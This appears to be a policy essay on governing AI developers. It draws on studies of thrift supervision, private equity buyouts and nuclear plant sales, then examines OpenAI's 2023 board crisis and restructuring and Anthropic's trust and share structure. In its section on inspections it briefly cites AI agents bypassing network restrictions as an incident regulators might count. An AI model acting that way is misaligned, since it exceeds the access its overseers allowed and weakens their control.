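An episode in American banking comes closer to testing the threat itself. In the 1980s, the regional supervisor of savings and loan associations (also called thrifts, which take deposits and mostly make home loans) had to move its headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas, and most of its supervision staff resigned rather than relocate. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that only two field agents remained to monitor almost 500 institutions.

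After this region lost almost all its supervisors, its thrifts still had to follow the same regulations as thrifts elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared the two groups and found that the thrifts in this region took much more risk. In 1986 the national authority sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

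The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reports that the thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which absorbs losses poorly. This made them more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because the depleted supervisor took longer to close insolvent ones.

A weak regional economy may also explain the results, since it could both increase risk and reduce supervision, as Manela (2018) pointed out in a discussion of the paper. Kandrac and Schlusche answer that similar institutions under a different supervisor showed none of the same patterns, which is good evidence against a purely local slump. The evidence still comes from a single episode in one region.

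In the release example, this is a fall in *p*, the chance that someone catches and blocks a hazard, while the written penalties stay the same. The fall affected every thrift in the region, including those that would not have been inspected anyway. But supervisors can also stop a risky practice directly, so not all of the extra risk came from managers losing their fear of supervisors.

Thrifts also resemble AI developers in that other people bear much of the loss when one fails. Deposit insurance gave savers little reason to watch what a thrift did with their money, which left few people to do the missing examiners' work.

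*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares top-ranked banks, which receive more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that receive less. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but their growth and profits were no lower.

### Three kinds of profit-seeking owner

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) used records from Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, to study how patients fared after such firms bought nursing homes. The homes began to take in healthier patients, which would make their death rates look better even if their care got worse.

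To deal with this, the researchers used how far patients lived from the homes. People often choose a home near where they live, so distance affects who goes to a private equity home but probably not how ill they are. With this correction, private equity ownership raised patients' mortality by 11%, so about 111 patients would die where 100 would have died otherwise. Private equity homes also had fewer nurses and complied less with care standards, which helps explain the extra deaths.

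The 11% applies to patients whose choice of home depends on distance, and others may have fared better or worse. The result also holds only if distance has no other connection with the risk of death, which nobody can fully prove.

By contrast, private equity buyouts reduced injuries at work. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied buyouts of publicly traded American companies between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that no private equity firm had bought, and followed both groups from four years before the buyout to four years after it. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group, or about four fewer injuries a year at an average-sized workplace of 448 employees.

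The injury figures came from the companies, so the new owners might only have reported fewer of their accidents. But government inspectors who arrived without warning also became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that private equity firms prefer to buy companies that are about to become safer. Injury rates at the two groups had moved together before the buyouts, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

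Safety did not improve more where the new owners replaced the board's chair or put their own executives on the board, and it improved less where the chief executive changed. Managers told the researchers that information was collected and checked more throughout the company, in some cases including safety figures. If they are right, the new owners improved safety more through monitoring than through their formal powers over appointments.

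The third case is about rare disasters. Around the end of the 1990s, many American states let competition set electricity prices, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared sold and unsold reactors and found that several measures of safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

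Hausman's article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. The utilities did not choose at random which reactors to sell. The study shows fewer ordinary problems, but no American reactor melted down in these years, so a lower risk of disaster is only an inference.

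### Why the results differ

Profit-seeking owners have a reason to prevent harm that costs them money. The table shows who probably bore the cost of harm in each case. These entries are judgements about the industries, not findings from the studies.

| Setting | What poor safety costs the owner | Who bears the rest | After the change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Little, unless the home loses patients or its licence | Patients and their families | Deaths up 11% |
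| Listed companies | Compensation, fines, lost production | Injured workers | Injuries down 11–15% |
| Nuclear plants | Electricity sales while a reactor is shut | The public, in a serious accident | Safety no worse, probably better |

Nursing homes lose little when they give poor care. Patients and families may find it hard to judge the care in advance, and moving a frail person is difficult. Constantine Yannelis, one of Gupta's co-authors, told Quartz that homes have little incentive to improve care or even to keep patients alive (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*). An earlier draft of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients* (2021), also points to heavy government subsidy, which can make what is profitable differ from what is good for patients.

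Customers who can judge quality would help, but they are not essential. People who buy electricity cannot see how carefully a reactor's staff work, and few shoppers know how many people got hurt making a product. In those industries, poor safety harms the owner in other ways.

The main cost of a reactor shutdown is lost revenue. As an invented example, suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day and an incident would shut it for 30 days. Maintenance that cuts the chance of the incident by 10 percentage points is then worth $3 million to an owner who bears the whole loss. If regulated prices let a utility recover 80% of the loss from its customers, the same maintenance is worth only $600,000 to it. In an earlier draft of *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2011) mentions the argument that private owners would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns.

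This incentive is much stronger when a regulator can stop the owner from restarting a reactor. But having a regulator is not enough, because owners must also lose more by breaking the rules than by following them. Nursing homes had care standards too, and compliance with them fell under private equity ownership.

The effect of a change of owner also depends on who the previous owner was. About 70% of American nursing homes operate for profit, according to Quartz, so the nursing home study mostly compares one kind of profit-seeking owner with another. In the workplace study, injuries fell more at companies that showed signs of pressure for short-term results, and a 2018 draft by Cohn and colleagues found no fall at companies that were already private. Private equity may therefore have reduced injuries partly by taking companies off the stock market. Cohn and colleagues treat this explanation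 as speculative, because companies under short-term pressure may differ in other ways.

Injuries also fell less when the buyers had borrowed more. This fits the argument that debt makes shareholders more willing to gamble, although the debt data cover only some of the buyouts.

### What carries over to AI developers?

The inspection studies apply best to an AI developer's known duties, such as running an agreed test, because an inspector can check these much as they would check a factory's machine guards. Watson's results suggest that some of the fixes would be cheap and that managers had just not got round to them. Even so, a reduction of the size seen in the workplace trials would lower a 1% yearly chance of disaster only to about 0.9%.

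Nobody could confirm such an improvement by counting disasters. Suppose 12 developers each had a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident every year. An accident would happen about every eight years on average, or about every 17 years if inspections halved the risk, and it would take many decades to tell the difference. The federal workplace trial needed thousands of sites to look for a much smaller effect on a common outcome.

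Regulators would have to count smaller events instead, such as AI agents bypassing network restrictions. This is reasonable if the same carelessness causes both minor incidents and disasters, an assumption implicit in Hausman's use of ordinary safety measures. The counts could mislead regulators if a developer became good at preventing the incidents they include but ignored a different kind of danger.

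There is also less agreement about what an AI inspector should look for. OSHA enforces nearly 1,000 individual standards, and the Indian regulator could compare a plant's emissions with a legal limit. AI developers write many of their own safety policies, and experts disagree about how much testing is enough. Without a clear standard, an inspector may only check that a policy exists and the paperwork is complete, which is roughly what limited California's injury-prevention rule. Fewer inspections by people who can run their own tests and question the staff would probably be better.

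Expert inspectors are hard to find and keep. The California State Auditor (2025) found that almost a third of Cal/OSHA's posts were vacant in the 2023–24 financial year, even though workplace safety is a much older profession than AI evaluation. Schubert and colleagues report that company visits by German state labour inspectors fell from about 624,000 in 1991 to about 134,000 in 2023. An AI regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers. The thrifts are an example of what can happen when the experts leave, even if no law changes.

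Targeting inspections would work differently for AI because a regulator overseeing a dozen frontier developers could visit all of them. Its main problem would be deciding where to look inside each one.

None of these studies tests a power to block a product before release. Workplace inspectors mostly order repairs and impose fines, so the evidence bears more on whether checks reduce harm than on whether managers work harder because they fear a veto. The thrift study is the best available evidence on fear of intervention, but it covers financial risks that trained examiners already knew how to recognise.

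Owners of AI developers probably face both kinds of incentive. Everyday failures can drive customers away. But when criminals use a model against strangers, or a model damages another company's systems, the developer may keep selling it, and its owners have about as little reason to prevent the harm as the owners of a nursing home with a long waiting list have to improve care. A public authority could change that by stopping sales after a serious incident until the developer had fixed the cause. The incident would then cost the owners revenue, as a shutdown does at a nuclear plant.

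## What happened when OpenAI's board used its power?

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later. This is the clearest case so far of an outside party using its strongest power over a leading AI developer, and the attempt failed. People disagree about whether the directors had too much freedom or too little power. The answer affects how much the nonprofit's current rights over OpenAI are worth.

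### What the directors could do

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's directors controlled. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the directors chose their own successors, and their only apparent duty was to the nonprofit's mission of building artificial general intelligence that is safe and benefits all of humanity. Microsoft came to own 49% of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board.

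OpenAI had also tried to keep money from influencing the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from law and AI experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, collects these rules from the company's own announcements. The rules could not force anyone to keep working for OpenAI.

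### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Altman, the chair Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the research organisation RAND. On 17 November, Sutskever and these three held a video call without Brockman and told Altman he was losing his job and his board seat. Brockman resigned in protest. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

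In their public statement, the directors accused Altman of a lack of candour that had hindered the board's work. For example, they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Press accounts that Fried and Reiter cite also mention personal tensions, worries about how fast OpenAI was turning research into products, and a quarrel over a paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have acted for reasons other than safety.

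Some of this came up again in court after Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a founding agreement. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them, and that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The testimony supports the directors' explanation of why they acted, although they had an interest in defending their decision. The verdict does not settle whether they were right, because the jury was deciding Musk's claims, not theirs.

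OpenAI's board could not block the release of ChatGPT because it only learned of the release afterwards. The directors had the formal right to stop it, but management had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Dismissing the chief executive a year later was a very blunt way to deal with the board's lack of information.

Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the announcement. It publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI but privately pressed the directors to bring Altman back, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

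On 19 November the directors refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced it would hire Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues for a new research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman and now said publicly that he regretted doing so.

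The board gave in on 22 November. All the directors except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Murati and Sutskever later left to found companies that could compete with OpenAI.

The investors had no vote in the decision. They got their way because the staff could leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Without that offer, an employee who threatened to quit would have risked leaving alone and having no job. Once Microsoft was ready to hire them and most of their colleagues had signed the letter threatening to quit, employees risked little by joining in, and the board had to believe them. The directors still controlled OpenAI's models and contracts, but these would have been worth much less without the people who worked on them.

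Money probably influenced the staff too, since many held a stake in the subsidiary. A Harvard Law Review note cited by Fried and Reiter calls employees with equity "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. It is unclear from the letter alone how many people signed for that reason. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a decision the board had explained in only a few sentences.

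### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter call OpenAI's directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people whom investors did not choose but who can put a company's stated purpose ahead of investors' profits. Such guardians are usually criticized for doing too little because they give way to investors, founders and staff, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. Investors cannot vote them out, and a company cannot easily tie their pay to results because nobody has a good measure of benefit to humanity. Without these restraints, guardians may hurt both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

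The first example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company that the consumer goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to give it an 11-seat board, with nine seats for independent directors who would choose their own successors. The board was to protect the company's progressive social mission and its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. According to the board, it objected to the closure of a Vermont factory in 2008, and Unilever kept the factory open.

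In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the man who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Its board objected to sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. An activist investor who had urged Unilever to end the boycott later joined Unilever's board. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, although it also published disappointing results that month.

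The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to the ice cream business in Israel and the territories. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company in 2025. The new owner set term limits that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

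Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors wanted a safer company and nearly wiped out the investors. But Altman stayed, most of the directors had to leave, and several researchers known for caution eventually left too. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They consider Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the guardians, less exposed to this danger.

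### How far does the comparison hold?

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission is sharply at odds with profit. They leave out the Hershey Company and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies also have a mission but need the company's profits to fund it, through a school at Hershey and medical research at Novo Nordisk. They also leave out Patagonia and Mozilla, which have no outside investors. These exclusions are sensible, but they leave only two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where investors could not dismiss the guardians.

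Both had a crisis, which says little about how common crises would be in general. If every such company had a 40% chance of one, two out of two would still have one 16% of the time. Counting years gives a milder impression. Ben & Jerry's ran for about 21 years before its crisis and OpenAI's subsidiary for about four, which makes two crises in 25 years. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere for a long time. Their successes are also harder to see, since a company has no reason to announce that its board talked it out of something. (Fried has a professional connection to the subject, which the paper discloses: he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.)

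Whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe depends on what would have happened without it. If the directors had done nothing, Altman would have stayed in charge, so his return is not a harm they caused. Most of them did lose their seats because of the dismissal, and some staff may have left because of it. Toner and McCauley later wrote about the loss of senior safety-focused people after Altman came back. But Sutskever and Murati reportedly had doubts about the company's pace before the crisis and might have left anyway. Both had also signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so it would be too simple to describe them as siding with safety against profit.

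Fried and Reiter do not measure OpenAI's safety effort before and after the crisis, such as by counting safety staff or computing power. Harm to the mission is therefore only a plausible inference from who left, and OpenAI's investors narrowly avoided most of the harm they faced. The failure is much clearer at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors wanted sales to stop but the sales became permanent.

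The crisis also had later effects that the paper's verdict leaves out. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's effort to restructure to Altman's dismissal and return. OpenAI at first wanted to end the nonprofit's control but ended up with a written agreement that lets a committee of the nonprofit halt releases. Whether the 2023 directors helped or harmed safety in the long run depends partly on what that committee does.

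A supporter of strong guardians could blame weak powers or poor execution. Weak powers are a good explanation for what happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors controlled neither the chief executive nor the assets that Unilever gave away. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that these directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. OpenAI's directors already had all the legal power they could have asked for, so more would not have helped.

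Poor execution explains more of what happened at OpenAI. The directors gave the company's largest investor only a few minutes' notice, chose an interim chief executive who soon sided with her predecessor, and lost the support of one director. A board that had prepared a successor and shown the staff its evidence might have won, but the investor could still have hired the whole research team.

Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors, who answer to people with money at risk. They are probably right. But ordinary directors would also be less likely to stop a profitable release that endangered people outside the company, and stopping such releases is the main reason to have guardians.

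A board may find it easier to halt a single release than to dismiss the chief executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directors expect a release to do 30 units of harm. Dismissing the chief executive would prevent it, but there is a 60% chance that the staff would then leave, which would do 100 units of harm to the mission. The expected harm from dismissal is 60 units, more than the release would do, so directors who could only dismiss would do nothing. If they could halt just that release, and doing so caused 10 units of harm, they would halt it. A chief executive who understands this can ignore the threat of dismissal except in extreme cases, but has to take the threat of a halt seriously. If the directors halted releases often, though, the staff might threaten to leave over that as well.

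### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own a large stake but not have control. Fried and Reiter attribute the plan partly to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that had made new funding conditional on a change. SoftBank wanted OpenAI to remove its cap on investors' profits, which limited them to a multiple of what they put in and sent anything above that to the nonprofit.

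Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The letter's main legal argument was that the attorneys general could make the nonprofit's directors serve the public as long as the nonprofit was in control, but under the plan only shareholders could sue the people running OpenAI's technology. Those shareholders would stand to gain financially from less attention to the mission.

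In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The final terms followed in October. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune that he would not oppose them in court. The table compares the terms with the safeguards the letter listed.

| Safeguard in the letter | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Kept for safety and security; on other matters directors balance the two |
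| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | Kept for the nonprofit, with added written conditions |
| Cap on investors' profits | Removed |
| Majority of independent directors | Required |
| The nonprofit owns any artificial general intelligence | Not among the conditions; the nonprofit gets access to research and models |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to success | The company must publish the charter that contains it |

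The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Its control comes from a special class of shares that lets it appoint every director. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months if holders of two thirds of their votes agree. The Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it chooses, so Fried and Reiter think this right gives the other shareholders little power.

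The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, and the California Attorney General's agreement applies this rule to everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides. An investor who lost money because the committee halted a release would therefore have a very weak case against the directors who complied. The committee's powers date from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, ten months after the crisis. The 2025 agreement also required a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Fried and Reiter point out that many AI projects are likely to raise safety issues, so the right could cover much of what the company does.

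Page Hedley, a critic and former OpenAI employee who helped organise the letters to the attorneys general, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt deployments two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

### Who sits on both boards?

After the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. The seven included Altman, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, the Foundation's chair. The agreement bars the eighth, Zico Kolter, from the company's board because he chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

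Directors who sit on both boards know a lot about the company, but they may have to decide as guardians whether to stop something they approved as company directors. To address this conflict, the agreement requires annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

The attorneys general also wanted less overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board within a year. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to meet this condition. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.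 California's wording instead refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already serving in October 2025.

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

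The committee's access to information still has gaps. Kolter receives everything that the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else the board gets about safety. With this access, he still would not have known about the launch of ChatGPT in advance, because management had not told the board. The committee gets the information it needs only if managers report to the board or if it asks its own questions.

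The committee would also need people to check the answers, but the published conditions give it no staff or budget of its own. The Foundation can call on the company's employees and models free of charge, and its board settles any dispute with the company over how much help it reasonably needs. This right is useful, especially for running independent tests. But the borrowed employees would go back to working for the managers whose models they had just examined, and in October 2025 seven of the Foundation board's eight members were also directors of the company.

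### Will anyone use these powers?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The directors did try to do so in 2023, so his objection is stronger as a prediction about their successors, who saw what happened to them. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board.

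Fried and Reiter think the new structure allows another crisis, but they also expect the board to be cautious about using its power in the near future. Rivals have caught up with OpenAI, so holding back a model would benefit the public less than it might have in 2023, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. The Foundation also gains money for its charitable work when the company does well. But Fried and Reiter argue that over several decades, new directors could behave in ways nobody now expects, as directors did at Ben & Jerry's.

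The attorneys general could step in if the Foundation neglected its mission. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter. None of these terms requires OpenAI to tell the state before it releases a model. Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices have the will, the means or the political influence to police the company effectively.

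The terms could also change. California's agreement doesn't expire, but the two sides can end it by mutual written consent. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the deal.

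## Does shielding a developer from its investors protect its safety effort?

Investors who want a quick release can punish a manager for spending time on safety, so taking power away from them might make a developer more careful. Anthropic is the main test. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but public shareholders cannot outvote its seven co-founders, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of its board. This lets the founders accept losses for the sake of safety, but it also protects them from shareholders who think they are being reckless.

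### What the trust can do

Anthropic explained the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a response to a gap in company law. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so directors tend to put shareholders' money first. The public, which has no contract with an AI developer, cannot charge it for the risks it creates. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already allowed its directors to weigh the public's interests against profit, but it wanted somebody who could hold them accountable for doing so.

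The trust is a body of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe how this power was to grow from one of five directors to two and then three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. They are lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, so they know it well but are not independent.

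Trustees also get advance notice of some major decisions and can ask for any information they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse a request in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive.

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trust cannot halt a release. It cannot dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. This would probably be too slow to stop a single release. It suits the longer-term role Anthropic had in mind, such as making sure the company's leaders have good reason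 to test models for catastrophic risks.

The trust is also easier to challenge in court for doing too much than for doing too little. Morley and colleagues say that Anthropic and groups of long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. They mention no similar right for the public, whereas state attorneys general can act if OpenAI's nonprofit neglects its mission. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by the website AI Lab Watch, suggests that shareholders might use their right to subvert the trust. In a comment on the post's LessWrong copy, a critic later said they were less worried after hearing that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules.

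### How shareholders could overrule it

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix a bad design. It therefore included a "failsafe" that let a large majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority grew as the trust gained power.

AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, published the figures after getting the company's charter from the state of Delaware. From November 2025, a change needed one of two things:

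- 85% of all the general votes, leaving out the trust's own shares; or
- separate approval from 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the shares from the first funding round, and 75% of the votes of the other preferred shares.

Before that date the first route needed only 75%, and the second only a simple majority of each group.

The charter also required the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of five, four directors would have had to agree, including at least two of the trust's three. This strong protection seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that shareholders could act without the trustees. AI Lab Watch suspected that the claim referred to the Trust Agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

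An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians wrecking a company, instead count the failsafe as an advantage over OpenAI's structure. A failsafe makes that outcome less likely, but it also makes it more likely that guardians will be unable to stop a company, which is the critic's concern.

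### How the trust used its rights

The trust was slow to use its powers. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce that director, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By AI Lab Watch's reading of the charter, the trust could elect three of the five directors from November 2024. Anthropic first said that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board about 17 months later, on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined.

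It was unclear which directors Anthropic was counting toward the trust's majority. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who pieced the history together from public announcements, first assumed that the trust had appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president. If so, the trust's majority depended on one of the managers it was supposed to oversee. The majority ended on 22 May anyway, when Kreps resigned and left three trust-appointed directors on a board of six.

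The trust also had trouble keeping its seats full. Two of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano (who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026), left within a year, and the trust was slow to replace them. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee, but he was no longer one by October.

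Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in the month before the listing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

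None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Kingston thought that they understood foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of AI, although he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of human extinction. thezvi, who read the listing documents closely, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, trustees who cannot judge the technical evidence have less real authority than their formal rights suggest. They could hire experts, but they would need to recognize when they need advice.

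### Who controls Anthropic now?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US stock market regulator before the listing, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Share of general votes | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors, the founders | 49.9% in total | Profits |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | None |
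| T (one share) | The trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | Profits; usually becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |

The founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast those votes on most matters. If no majority agrees, the votes are generally cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore does not control Anthropic on his own. But the other six founders work for the company he runs, so they are not an independent check on him.

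A founder can lose this vote by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct or another serious cause. At OpenAI in 2023, staff got what they wanted by threatening to leave. But a single Anthropic founder who resigned in protest would lose her vote and leave the others in charge. If five of the seven left, however, the special share would start to expire. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that, under the final prospectus, Anthropic would buy the share back for nothing once there had been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row and a further 450 days had passed.

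The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, says the trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The founders' share and the Class A shares elect the other three, who include Dario and Daniela Amodei. However, thezvi warns that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the rest. If the trust could not fill that seat freely, it would be sure of controlling only three of the seven, so its majority depends on the terms for that seat.

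Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominations and governance committee, according to another Reuters report, carried by KSL. So a structure meant to make directors more independent of investors has also given a senior manager a larger role in choosing them. The board also has a separate safety and risk committee, but its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, are not managers at Anthropic.

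### Did the shareholders' override survive?

The power to overrule the trust seems to have moved from investors to the founders and staff. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much of their Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity.

Published accounts of the filing do not make clear whether the old 85% rule still exists alongside this. Even if it does, outside investors could no longer use it by themselves, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general votes. Reaching 85% would require the founders' votes and about 70% of the Class A votes.

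The listing has therefore removed much of the advantage that Fried and Reiter saw in Anthropic's structure. It has also changed what the trust can do to the managers, who have less reason to fear an outside party if they can together overrule it. In the release example, this lowers *p*, the chance that somebody catches and blocks a hazardous model.

The founders would still need the support of the staff, and a public fight with a former head of the Federal Reserve could embarrass a listed company. The trust should also become stronger with time, because its share has no expiry date, while the employees' special shares expire when the founders' share does. After those shares expire, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a buyer or an activist investor to replace the directors quickly.

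### Why shielding can work either way

In the release example, impatient investors halved the manager's effort from 0.2 to 0.1. A share structure that kept them from punishing delay would restore it to 0.2.

But shareholders may also contribute to *L*, the 20 that he loses from a hazardous release, because they might dismiss him after a disaster. Suppose that fear of dismissal accounts for 6 of the 20. The structure removes both threats, so his effort rises only to 0.14. If that fear accounted for 15, his effort would fall to 0.05. Shielding raises his effort only if fear of dismissal accounts for less than 10 of the 20.

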